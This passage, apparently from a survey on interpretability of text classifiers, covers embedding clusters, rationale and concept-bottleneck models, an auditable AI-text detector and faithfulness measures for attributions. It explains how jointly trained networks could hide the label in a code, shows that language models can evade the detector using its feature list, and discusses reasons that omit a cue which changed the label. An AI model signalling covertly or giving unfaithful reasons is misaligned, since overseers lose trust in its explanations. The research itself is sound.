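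The annotators in the LACOAT study had seen the text and the prediction, which makes it much easier to find a cluster helpful. Garg and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, without the sentences, and asked them to guess the model's label. The annotators were right 54% of the time with LACOAT-style clusters, which is close to chance, and 78% with the codebook. The model had mislabelled about half of these sentences, so annotators would have scored about 50% if the word clouds had reflected only the true sentiment. The codebook's groups therefore seem to reflect something about the model's own decisions, including its mistakes.

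In the same study, Garg and colleagues ran a version of the fairer subtraction test. In eight of the nine settings they tried, removing the direction of the group that contained a text's most important word lowered accuracy more than removing the direction of another group in use.

All of the strongest results so far come from fine-tuned encoders. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, compared a codebook, k-means and LACOAT on fine-tuned encoders and on two language models that received only a prompt, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They removed the direction of a text's assigned group from the embedding that determines the label and measured the change in the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for the codebook:

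| Task | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prompted | Qwen2.5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Toxic comments | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

K-means and LACOAT showed the same gap between fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models. This may be because fine-tuning fills an encoder's last layer with information about the label, while a language model needs that layer to predict any word in its vocabulary. The clusters in prompted models still have some meaning, though. In the LACOAT experiments, 67% of the last-layer clusters in Llama 2 came almost entirely from texts with one sentiment, compared with 95% in RoBERTa. Llama 2 had not been fine-tuned for sentiment, so the prompt may have been enough to organise its embeddings around the task.

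Yu and colleagues compared about 400 codebook groups with the features of an existing SAE for Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model and the newest in these comparisons. Removing a text's codebook group changed the model's confidence by 0.30 on both film reviews and toxic comments, while removing the text's strongest SAE feature changed it by 0.06 and 0.09 respectively. The comparison favours the codebook, because an SAE spreads information over several features and the test removed only one. But a few hundred groups are easier to read through than thousands of features, and training the codebook on larger collections took little time and memory. In a separate timing test, it processed 500,000 embeddings in nine minutes with 2.5 GB of memory, whereas LACOAT needed three and a half hours for 100,000.

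None of these studies includes the largest commercial models, whose internal embeddings customers cannot see.

### Clusters that follow something other than the label

This kind of check can fail in an informative way. Suppose a sentiment classifier sorts 400 reviews into two clusters of 200, each half positive and half negative. Both clusters are neutral under the 95% rule. If one contains the film reviews and the other the phone reviews, the model has grouped the texts by topic. This would be unremarkable in a middle layer, but in the last layer it would suggest that the embeddings are organised around something other than sentiment, even if the classifier is accurate.

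Format and source can have the same effect. A model may put reviews with bullet points in one cluster and reviews in full sentences in another, or separate two websites because each adds its own footer. Hawasly and colleagues mention earlier research in which clusters of sentence embeddings separated texts by domain, such as the field they came from. Whether such grouping is a failure depends on the labels. In the news classifier of Yu and colleagues, one group contained baseball players and another English football clubs, which is desirable in a model that has to recognise sports news.

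Clusters can also reveal groupings that a developer would not want a classifier to use. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "aunt", even in sentences that did not indicate anyone's sex. It also grouped names by region of origin when the context did not mention the region. They give the example of a loan application, where the origin of an applicant's name should play no part. These clusters come from BERT before fine-tuning, so a classifier built on it may not use them.

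The most misleading clusters are those that pass the 95% rule for the wrong reason. Suppose 97 of the 100 reviews in a cluster are positive, but all 100 come from the same shop's website. The cluster counts as positive, although the model may have grouped the reviews by the site's layout. The site's negative reviews can help to show whether the model grouped by source or by opinion. If the collection contains only three of them and all three are in this cluster, the model has probably grouped by source. If it contains 60 and the other 57 are in clusters with negative reviews from other sites, opinion affects the grouping more than the website does.

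## The case for classifiers that give their own explanations

Word attributions, patching and clustering are all ways of trying to work out what a finished classifier did. A developer can instead build a classifier that produces an explanation together with the label. Linear word-count models already do this, but keeping some of their transparency is harder in a model that can handle negation, as in "not good".

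### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should use models that people can interpret directly instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can follow. One reason is that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model it explains, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot tell which explanations to trust.

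Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

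This part of the argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which imitate the classifier. Leave-one-out only records what the classifier did, and can do so with complete accuracy. Rudin objects that explanations of this kind leave out too much. For example, a map of the image regions that a network relies on can look almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

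Opaque models cause practical trouble too. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge would be able to see such an omission at once in a transparent model, but may not know that COMPAS has it.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, particularly for data with meaningful features, such as the entries on a form. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them made a significant difference.

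Text is a less favourable case, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. On Gupta's support tickets, the linear model made 32 more errors per thousand than the fine-tuned DistilBERT. Some organisations would accept the extra errors for a model they can read. Madsen (2024) argues more generally, in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, that models that developers describe as interpretable by design are either not really interpretable or too constrained to perform well across many tasks.

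Someone also has to pay for designing the constraints and, often, for labeling extra data. Rudin adds that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a few public rules did the same job, and she sees policy as the only way around this.

### Choosing the words before the label

A rationale model splits the work between two networks. A selector reads the whole text x and picks a subset of the words, the rationale r. A predictor then computes the label from those words alone:

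r = select(x)

label = predict(r)

If two texts have the same rationale, they must get the same label. No attribution method can guarantee this for an ordinary classifier, because every word can affect the output.

Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2020), in *RANCC*, built a rationale model for film reviews and news articles. The selector gives each word a probability, using the words near it as well as the word itself, and keeps as many words as the user has asked for. Picking words is an all-or-nothing step, which makes ordinary training by gradients difficult. RANCC's training therefore includes the term

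−λ Σ A · log p(selected words | text)

where A is 1 if the predictor got the label right and 0 if it did not. Selections that lead to correct labels become more likely. On reviews cut to 50 words, RANCC needed only 10% of the words, or five per review, to match the accuracy of a similar network that read all 50.

The guarantee covers which words the predictor used but not how it used them. Suppose the selector keeps "not" and "good" and the predictor returns "negative". The predictor might work like network A or like network C, or it might ignore "good" and respond to "not" alone. Babiker and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier rationale models. To address it, they group the rationales around one vector per label, but a user then learns little from a rationale's group beyond the label itself.

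The selector is also a neural network, and nothing explains its choices. If it keeps only "good" from "not good", the predictor will probably return "positive". The explanation that the label came from "good" would be true, but it would omit the step that caused the mistake, in which the selector dropped "not".

RANCC's guarantee also has a gap. Before the predictor reads the selected words, the model multiplies each word's vector by its selection probability, which depends on the entire text. In principle, the scaled vectors could carry information about the words the predictor is not supposed to see.

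### Passing the label in code

Training the two networks together creates a more serious problem. Suppose the selector may keep only one word, and every review contains "the" and "was". The selector could classify the whole review itself, then keep "the" if the review is positive and "was" if it is negative. The predictor would only have to learn which word stands for which sentiment. Every prediction could be correct, but the explanation for every positive review would be the word "the".

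The training objective does not discourage this, since it rewards correct labels. In RANCC's objective, A would be 1 for every review. Grouping the rationales would not help either, because rationales that are always "the" would form a very tight group. There are also far more possible rationales than a code would require. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five words from a review of 50 different words, and two labels require only two messages.

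A real model might well do something less extreme, such as keeping four relevant words and using a comma as the fifth to signal "negative". People may not notice, because four sensible words make a plausible rationale. They also can't rely on their own sense of what is relevant, because the question mark was real evidence of a negative opinion in Pang and colleagues' film reviews. A better check is to give the rationales to a second classifier, trained separately on ordinary reviews. If the second classifier can't recover the labels from rationales that the original predictor labels easily, the selector and the predictor are probably using a code.

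### Computing the label from named concepts

A concept bottleneck explains the label in terms of ideas that need not appear as words in the text. One part of the network scores the text on a list of named concepts, and a linear layer computes the label from those scores:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Suppose the concepts for film reviews are "praise", with a weight of 2, and "complaint", with a weight of −2, and b is 0. If "not good" scores 0.1 for praise and 0.85 for complaint, the logit for "positive" is 0.2 − 1.7 = −1.5, the same as in the toy classifier. A user can see that complaint accounts for nearly all of it. A user who disagrees with the complaint score can set it to 0, which raises the logit to 0.2 and changes the label. This does not explain how the network got 0.85 from the two words.

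The last step is therefore as transparent as a word-count model, provided that the scores measure only the concepts they are named after. They can also carry information about the label, a problem called leakage. Suppose that, among reviews that mention the plot, the concept "mentions the plot" scores 0.9 for positive reviews and 0.6 for negative ones. Both scores are above a cut-off of 0.5, so the model detects the concept correctly in all of them. But a linear layer with a weight of 10 and b = −7.5 turns 0.9 into a logit of 1.5 and 0.6 into −1.5. The layer then classifies the sentiment of all these reviews correctly, but gives the same explanation for positive and negative ones, that the review mentions the plot.

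The list of concepts may also be incomplete. Without a concept for acting, the model has to either ignore reviewers' opinions of the acting or let them affect the score for another concept. A very long list avoids this but makes the explanations tedious to read.

### Finding the concepts automatically

Two methods from 2025 try to get a good list without asking people to write one. CT-CBM, which Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, converts a fine-tuned classifier into a concept bottleneck. A language model with 9 billion weights lists the topics of each text, and the software clusters these into candidate concepts. Each candidate gets a score equal to

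(importance for the classifier's labels) × (ease of detecting it in the embeddings)

so a concept that matters but is hard to detect ranks low. CT-CBM starts with enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds.

CT-CBM decides when to stop adding concepts by training two versions of the model in each round, one that uses only the named concepts and one with an extra connection that carries unnamed information from the embedding directly to the label. When the first version reaches 95% of the second's performance, CT-CBM treats the list of concepts as complete and discards the extra connection. During training, this connection also carries unnamed information that might otherwise end up in the concept scores, which should reduce leakage.

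These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Accuracy of original BERT | Accuracy of CT-CBM | Number of concepts | Concept detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 74.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 92.9 |
| Legal provisions | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 80.2 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 84.5 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 62.3 |

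Two earlier methods needed between 41 and 78 concepts for the same datasets and detected them less accurately. CT-CBM loses almost no accuracy except on medical abstracts, where it loses six points. The stopping rule does not prevent such a loss because it compares the two new versions with each other, not with the original BERT.

Concept detection is the weaker part. The concept labels in the table come from running a language model on each text for each concept, which takes a lot of computation. With CT-CBM's own labels, which take less, detection on news topics dropped from 74.5 to 52.1, yet the accuracy of the final label rose slightly to 91.1%. The two runs used different concepts, so this comparison is weak evidence. Still, if the final labels stay accurate when concept detection is often wrong, the concept scores may carry information that their names don't describe. Bhan and colleagues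 did not measure this leakage directly, and as the plot example shows, even perfect detection would not rule it out.

In an intervention test, correcting up to four concept scores per text raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on news and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. The scores must therefore correspond at least partly to their names, which gives more reason to trust those names.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ECO-Concept, a model that learns its concepts while it learns the task. The model divides each token's attention among 20 concepts, adds up the attention that each concept receives, and computes the label from these 20 totals. At first, the concepts have no names and may make no sense to a person.

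GPT-4o then describes what the texts that most activate a concept have in common. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gets only this description and highlights the matching words in new texts. The difference between its highlights and the concept's real attention is added to the training loss, with more weight on the concepts that affect the label most. A concept that can't be described in words therefore increases the loss, and training changes it or makes it less active.

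ECO-Concept matched or slightly beat its RoBERTa baseline on all seven datasets. It scored the same as RoBERTa on film reviews (93.7%) and news (94.1%), and 69.7% against RoBERTa's 68.2% on restaurant reviews. People found its concepts easier to understand than those of three other methods. When shown four examples, one of which did not belong to the concept, they picked out the odd one 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

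However, only 60% to 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, so out of 20 concepts, three to eight contributed to the label without meaning anything a user could recognise. The highlighted words can also mislead, because the vector for "good" already contains information from "not" by the time ECO-Concept assigns it to a concept.

### Building interpretability into a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took the concept bottleneck much further. They trained Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights, to use named concepts from the start. Their definition of a faithful attribution has two conditions:

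- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts what will happen when somebody changes the input or a concept, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model has met changes of this kind during training.

Agreement requires that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ is the change that the attribution implies, and ξ is the tolerance. If someone deletes "good" from "not good", the word's Shapley value differs from the observed change by 1.5. Leave-one-out has no error for single deletions, but the sum of its two values is off by 3 if someone deletes both words. Whether an attribution is faithful in this sense therefore depends on which changes the user has in mind.

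Validity concerns the comparison text. If a classifier was never trained on texts with gaps, its score for "[gap] good" may reflect the unfamiliar gap more than the absence of "not". Madsen's 2024 thesis addressed this by hiding random tokens during fine-tuning. Existing attribution methods were then consistently faithful, whereas on ordinary versions of the same models their faithfulness varied by model and task. Steerling-8B extends the idea to pretraining, where it learns by filling in masked tokens.

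To make the concepts part of the computation, the model splits its last embedding h into three parts before computing any output:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The output layer is linear, so the logit of every next token is the sum of the parts' contributions. In a prompted classifier, one could split the logit for "negative" this way. The known concepts come from a library of 33,732 labels, which a language model compiled from millions of documents. The unknown concepts are directions that the model learned without labels.

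The sum is always exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were nonsense. Madsen and colleagues recognise this and use several training penalties to push information out of the remainder. They also report how much of each logit comes from concepts, but that measure includes unknown concepts as well as known ones. If known concepts contribute −0.9 to a logit of −1.5, unknown ones −0.5 and the remainder −0.1, the measure is 93%, although known concepts account for only 60% of the logit.

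The names are also imperfect. When nine people saw the words most typical of 100 concepts, they recognised a single idea in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. A concept may also contain information that its name doesn't reveal. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable named "sports" may contain information about gender. The attribution would still correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but the user would misunderstand what had changed.

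Steerling-8B computes word attributions using integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The model is trained on inputs containing the mask, but the method also runs it on blends of the mask and the real word, which training does not cover. As with networks A and B, how the model behaves on these blends can change the attributions.

The results are a strong reply to the argument about accuracy. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the performance lost by adding concepts did not grow with scale, and all four measures of interpretability improved. The concept module makes up 4% of the weights. The main expense is probably the data, since the team had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts. The benchmarks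 tested general ability, so they do not show how well the concepts explain a particular classification task.

### A detector of AI-written text that people can audit

Schools, publishers and conferences use classifiers to detect AI-written text, and a wrong label can amount to an accusation of cheating. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) replaced the opaque part of such a detector with features that have descriptions. They used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the embeddings of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion weights, as separate features. A second language model described each feature in at most 20 words.

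Dugan and colleagues then tested each description by having the language model predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 texts. They kept a feature only if the predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with its real responses. A logistic regression computes the label from the remaining features, so each feature's contribution is its value times a weight.

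They compared three versions with a fine-tuned Gemma 2 and with a linear model on 930 features of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech. All the figures are F1 scores:

| Detector | Same source as training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on style features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 (opaque) | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of the fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
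| Features of the original Gemma 2 | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| The same, with autoencoders adapted to the task | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The COLING and RAID test sets contain kinds of text that differ from the training data. On COLING, the features of the fine-tuned detector did as badly as the detector, as one would hope of a faithful explanation. The adapted features of the original Gemma 2 did far better. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, they caught 89.2% of AI texts, while the opaque detector caught 53.2%. This supports Rudin's position in an unexpected way, because the best auditable detector replaced the opaque one rather than explaining it.

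To test the explanations, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. If the explanations are right, removing features with large contributions should change the score most. For AI-written peer reviews, the rank correlation between a feature's contribution and the effect of removing it was about 0.8. For general text it was only 0.41 to 0.62, and for the unadapted features the score moved in the expected direction 60% of the time. The test is noisy because the rewriting also changed other features.

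The features for peer reviews are specific. Double colons after bold headings occurred in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 GPT-4o reviews. The word "thorough" counted as evidence of Llama, and starting sentences with "I" counted as evidence of a human. An auditor can remove any of these features but has to decide which ones are shortcuts. The double colons, for example, are strong evidence of GPT-4o only as long as nobody changes the model's formatting.

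However, the information that makes a classifier auditable can also help people evade it. A language model that received the list of active features, and updated it over three rounds of editing, disguised 60% to 100% of AI texts as human. A plain request to make the text sound more human succeeded in at most 8.7% of cases. An innocent student could use the same list to contest an accusation, but some feature descriptions would be too broad for that purpose. In an informal check, only about half were almost perfectly accurate, and the rest tended to omit a condition. For example, a feature described as responding to "Tom" might do so only after "Hello".

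### Reasons that a language model writes

A prompted language model can give a reason in ordinary sentences, without any special architecture. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text reasons from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out steps before its answer. Sentences can express things that highlighted words cannot. In fact-checking, for example, highlights may mark the same name in the claim and the evidence, but a sentence can state that the evidence supports the claim.

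The order of the label and the explanation matters for faithfulness. If the model writes "negative, because 'not' reverses 'good'", it has produced the label before the first word of the reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the label. If the model writes its reasoning first, that text becomes part of the input from which it computes the label and can affect the result, but the model might have produced the same label without it.

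Madsen and colleagues argue that such reasoning fails their agreement condition, because ordinary training does not tie the written text to the computation behind the answer. This is a reason not to trust the stated reasons by default, but only tests can establish whether they are usually false.

One test is to edit the words that the model cites as its reason. If the model cites "not" as the reason for its label of "not good", a researcher deletes "not" and runs the model again. In the toy classifier the label changes, which supports the reason. If the model had cited "good", deleting it would change the score but not the label, so comparing only labels would miss the word's effect. Comparing only labels would also wrongly reject "awful" as the reason for the label of a review that contains both "awful" and "terrible", since either word is enough to produce that label. Deleting the same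 number of uncited words provides a useful comparison.

Another test is to ask the model for the smallest edit that would change its label, then submit the edited text in a new conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the result. Madsen's thesis mentions hiring systems that favoured "Chess club member" over "Women's Chess Club member". Suppose such a system rejects an applicant and writes that two more years of experience would have changed the outcome. If it still rejects the application with two years added, but accepts one without the word "Women's", the stated reason was wrong.

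This test is less informative for film reviews, because almost anyone can make a review positive by changing "not good" to "good". A correct edit may therefore reflect knowledge of English rather than of the model's own decision. Researchers can control for this by having a different model propose the edit. Only the first model's advantage over the second is evidence that its explanation contains information specific to that model.

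The third test adds a cue that should not affect the label, such as a note in the prompt that the user expects the label to be "positive". The researcher runs each text with and without the note. Suppose the note changes the label of 20 texts out of 100, and it appears in the model's stated reason for five of those 20. For the other 15, the reason omits something that changed the label. The 80 unchanged texts serve as a control. If the note appears in the reasons for a quarter of those as well, the five mentions are weak evidence that the stated reasons reflect what changed the label, because the note appears equally often when it has no effect.

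Madsen's thesis developed tests of faithfulness for stated reasons and found that the results depended on the model and the task. Some combinations did produce faithful reasons, which is better than sceptics who see such reasons as mere stories would expect, and no worse than what the thesis found for post hoc explanations of ordinary models. But because the results vary, a company can learn little about the model that sorts its support tickets from another model's good result on film reviews. Madsen thinks a change in training might make stated reasons reliable, as random masking did for attributions.

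Work since then has tried to improve both the reasons and the tests. Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether existing tests of chain-of-thought reasoning are reliable. It also develops two methods that use highlighted input words to guide the written reason, giving it some connection to measurements of the model. If the highlights are wrong, though, the written reason will probably repeat the error in a more convincing form.

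## Do word attributions report what the model relied on?

Word attributions are calculated from the classifier itself, which gives them a better claim to faithfulness than the reasons a language model writes. But different methods can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four attribution methods to a BERT sentiment classifier and a sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" scored highest in the sentence by gradient size, lowest by both LIME and gradient times input, and somewhere in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it had done so here.

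### Three measures of faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness change the text and compare the classifier's response with what the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues examine three well-known measures of this kind. In the formulas below, s(x) is the classifier's score for the label it predicted for text x.

Infidelity treats the attributions as predictions. If a word has an attribution of 2, deleting it should lower the score by 2, and deleting several words should lower the score by the sum of their attributions. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

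infidelity = E [ ( Σ_i φ_i I_i − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

Here φ_i is the attribution of word i, and I_i is 1 if the test deletes that word and 0 if it doesn't. The tester chooses which deletions to average over, and a lower value is better.

The other two measures grade a rationale R, usually the few words with the highest attributions, and use the probability of the label as the score:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

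comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

If the rationale R contains everything the classifier needed, keeping only R should leave the probability almost unchanged, so a low sufficiency figure is good (despite the name). If the classifier depended on R, deleting it should lower the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness figure is good.

The toy classifier labels "not good" negative with a probability of 0.82. If the rationale is "not", keeping only that word gives 0.62 and deleting it gives 0.12, so sufficiency is 0.20 and comprehensiveness is 0.70. For "good" the two figures swap, which makes "not" the better rationale on both measures. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank "not" first, so they score the same on both measures, which depend only on the words chosen and not on the attribution values.

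Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also contradict each other. In the review that contains both "awful" and "terrible", either word is enough to lower the logit by 2. As a rationale, "awful" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because the classifier gives the same output from that word alone. It also has the worst possible comprehensiveness, 0, because "terrible" still lowers the logit by 2 when "awful" is removed.

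### How the choice of test decides the winner

With infidelity, the outcome depends on which deletions the tester includes. For "not good", leave-one-out gives "good" −1 and "not" −3.5, while Shapley values give them +0.5 and −2. The table compares these attributions with what happens to the logit for "positive":

| Deleted | s(x) − s(x − I) | Leave-one-out predicts | Squared error | Shapley values predict | Squared error |
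|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | −1 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 2.25 |
| "not" | −3.5 | −3.5 | 0 | −2 | 2.25 |
| both words | −1.5 | −4.5 | 9 | −1.5 | 0 |

Leave-one-out does better if the test deletes one word at a time, and Shapley values do better if it deletes both. The two methods do equally well when one deletion in five removes both words. No pair of numbers is right in all three rows. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best compromise is 0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not", with an average error of 1.

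One might blame negation for this, but Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which adding a feature never lowers the score. Their model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, using the top two features of each as the rationale:

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
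|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different set of attributions does best on each measure. Those in the top row exactly predict the effect of deleting any one feature, but they come last on the other two measures. The two features they rank highest produce a score of only 1 on their own, because they have little effect without the other two features.

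Faithfulness measures also rank attribution methods differently on real classifiers. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) scored eight attribution methods on a film-review classifier using four measures of faithfulness. Saliency, which uses the raw gradient, came first on softened versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness but last on a measure of how fast accuracy falls as the top-ranked words are removed. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, came first on that measure and second to last on softened comprehensiveness. LIME came first on the fourth measure.

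Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which comparisons to make, how to score the model's response to each one, and how to aggregate the scores. They write the general form as

faithfulness = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the scoring rule and A the aggregation, and they rewrite eight existing measures in this way. Infidelity, for instance, scores each comparison by its squared error and averages the results. A related measure, faithfulness correlation, checks only whether larger sums of attributions go with larger changes in the score.

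They conclude that a better measure would not settle the disagreement between the existing ones. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but an attribution does not come with a definite claim whose accuracy could be checked. A highlighted word might mean that the label depends on the word, or that the word is enough to produce the label. Whoever uses the explanation has to say which is meant and justify that choice by the explanation's purpose.

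This seems right for measures that use only outputs. It doesn't cover tests that alter the model, which Shanklin and colleagues set aside. None of their eight measures could distinguish networks A and C on the four toy texts.

### What a lender's purpose settles

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the reasons that a US lender must give for refusing credit. They study a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The bank's illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a profile close to the approval threshold is easier to justify, because the refusal notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

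The purpose of the notice does not determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

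Leave-one-out would catch this case, but it fails when two factors are both bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one factor then changes nothing, so both get 0, as "awful" and "terrible" did. A bank could report both kinds of result, but it would then need a rule for which to put first in the notice.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about finding one explanation that satisfies everyone. They prove that an explanation would be optimal on ten measures at once if its summed attributions tracked the effect of every set of deletions better than any alternative's. The phrase "not good" suggests why such an explanation may not exist. Their attributions are never negative, so the two words together can't score less than "not" alone. But deleting both words moves the logit by only 1.5, while deleting "not" alone moves it by 3.5.

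The network that Guo and colleagues trained to approximate this ideal achieved the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks. However, they also used the ten measures to select the explanations it learned from, which gave it an advantage over methods that were not tuned to those measures.

### Texts with missing words

A tester who knows which deletions matter may still misjudge a word's effect, because deleting the word leaves an unfamiliar gap that may also change the classifier's output. Suppose any gap lowers the logit for "positive" by 1.5, whatever word is missing. Deleting "not" from "not good" would then give a logit of 0.5 instead of 2, and "not" would appear to contribute −2 instead of −3.5. The output alone doesn't show how much of the change comes from the missing word and how much from the gap.

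*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports tests of classifiers on inputs with every token masked. The best a classifier can do on such inputs is to choose the most common label. After ordinary fine-tuning, models did worse than that, so the masks themselves must have been pushing them towards wrong labels.

This makes some findings about explanations hard to interpret. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned a legal version of BERT on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The penalty changed neither accuracy nor fairness, but the sufficiency of SHAP explanations got worse with all five random seeds. A control version with shuffled word pairs had the same effect. SHAP may have become less faithful to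 the new models, or the penalty may have changed how the models respond to text with most of its words missing, which matters much less to anyone who classifies complete documents.

### Three remedies and their limits

One remedy, known as ROAR, is to remove the top-ranked features from the training and test data, train a new model and measure how far its accuracy falls. The incomplete test inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on. But it is a different model, so if the original relied on "awful", the new one may learn to use "terrible" instead, and its accuracy will hardly fall even though the attribution was right. Removing words in several rounds reduces this problem, because later rounds can remove the substitutes too. Bastings and colleagues cite a study that did this with LSTM classifiers and found that the performance of the attribution methods depended on the task.

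Another is to fine-tune on a mixture of intact and randomly masked texts, the step that made attributions consistently faithful in Madsen's thesis. In the experiments in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, this did not reduce accuracy on intact text, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and was unstable on two tasks. The models handled completely masked text sensibly. Developers can do this with their own classifier, but an auditor who did so would change the model under examination. This fine-tuning also doesn't resolve the disagreement over "not good", since the toy classifier has a well-defined score for each of the four texts.

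A gentler alternative is to delete words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attributions. After scaling the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, a softened sufficiency test keeps word i with probability s_i and sets its embedding to zero otherwise. If D is the resulting change in the model's output probabilities and D₀ is the change when all the embeddings are zero, then

softened sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

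Softened comprehensiveness is D / D₀ when the test keeps each word with probability 1 − s_i instead. Higher is better for both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found a flaw in this test. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, which raises its softened sufficiency whether or not it picked the right words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got 0.132 on softened sufficiency, and the best of six established methods got 0.089.

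To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, which they choose so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the whole curve.

Huang and Chan compared eight methods on the open language models Llama and Mistral. After the correction, all eight beat random scores on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness, two or three of the eight still averaged below random with each model. With one of the models, all eight did worse than random on a set of short film reviews. They can't tell whether the methods rank the words badly or the models need context that isolated words don't provide. Zero embeddings are also still unlike anything in natural text.

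The correction also casts doubt on earlier results. In Dhaini and colleagues' comparison, the two methods that spread their scores most evenly over the words also had the highest softened comprehensiveness, perhaps only because they deleted more of the text.

### Tests with a known answer

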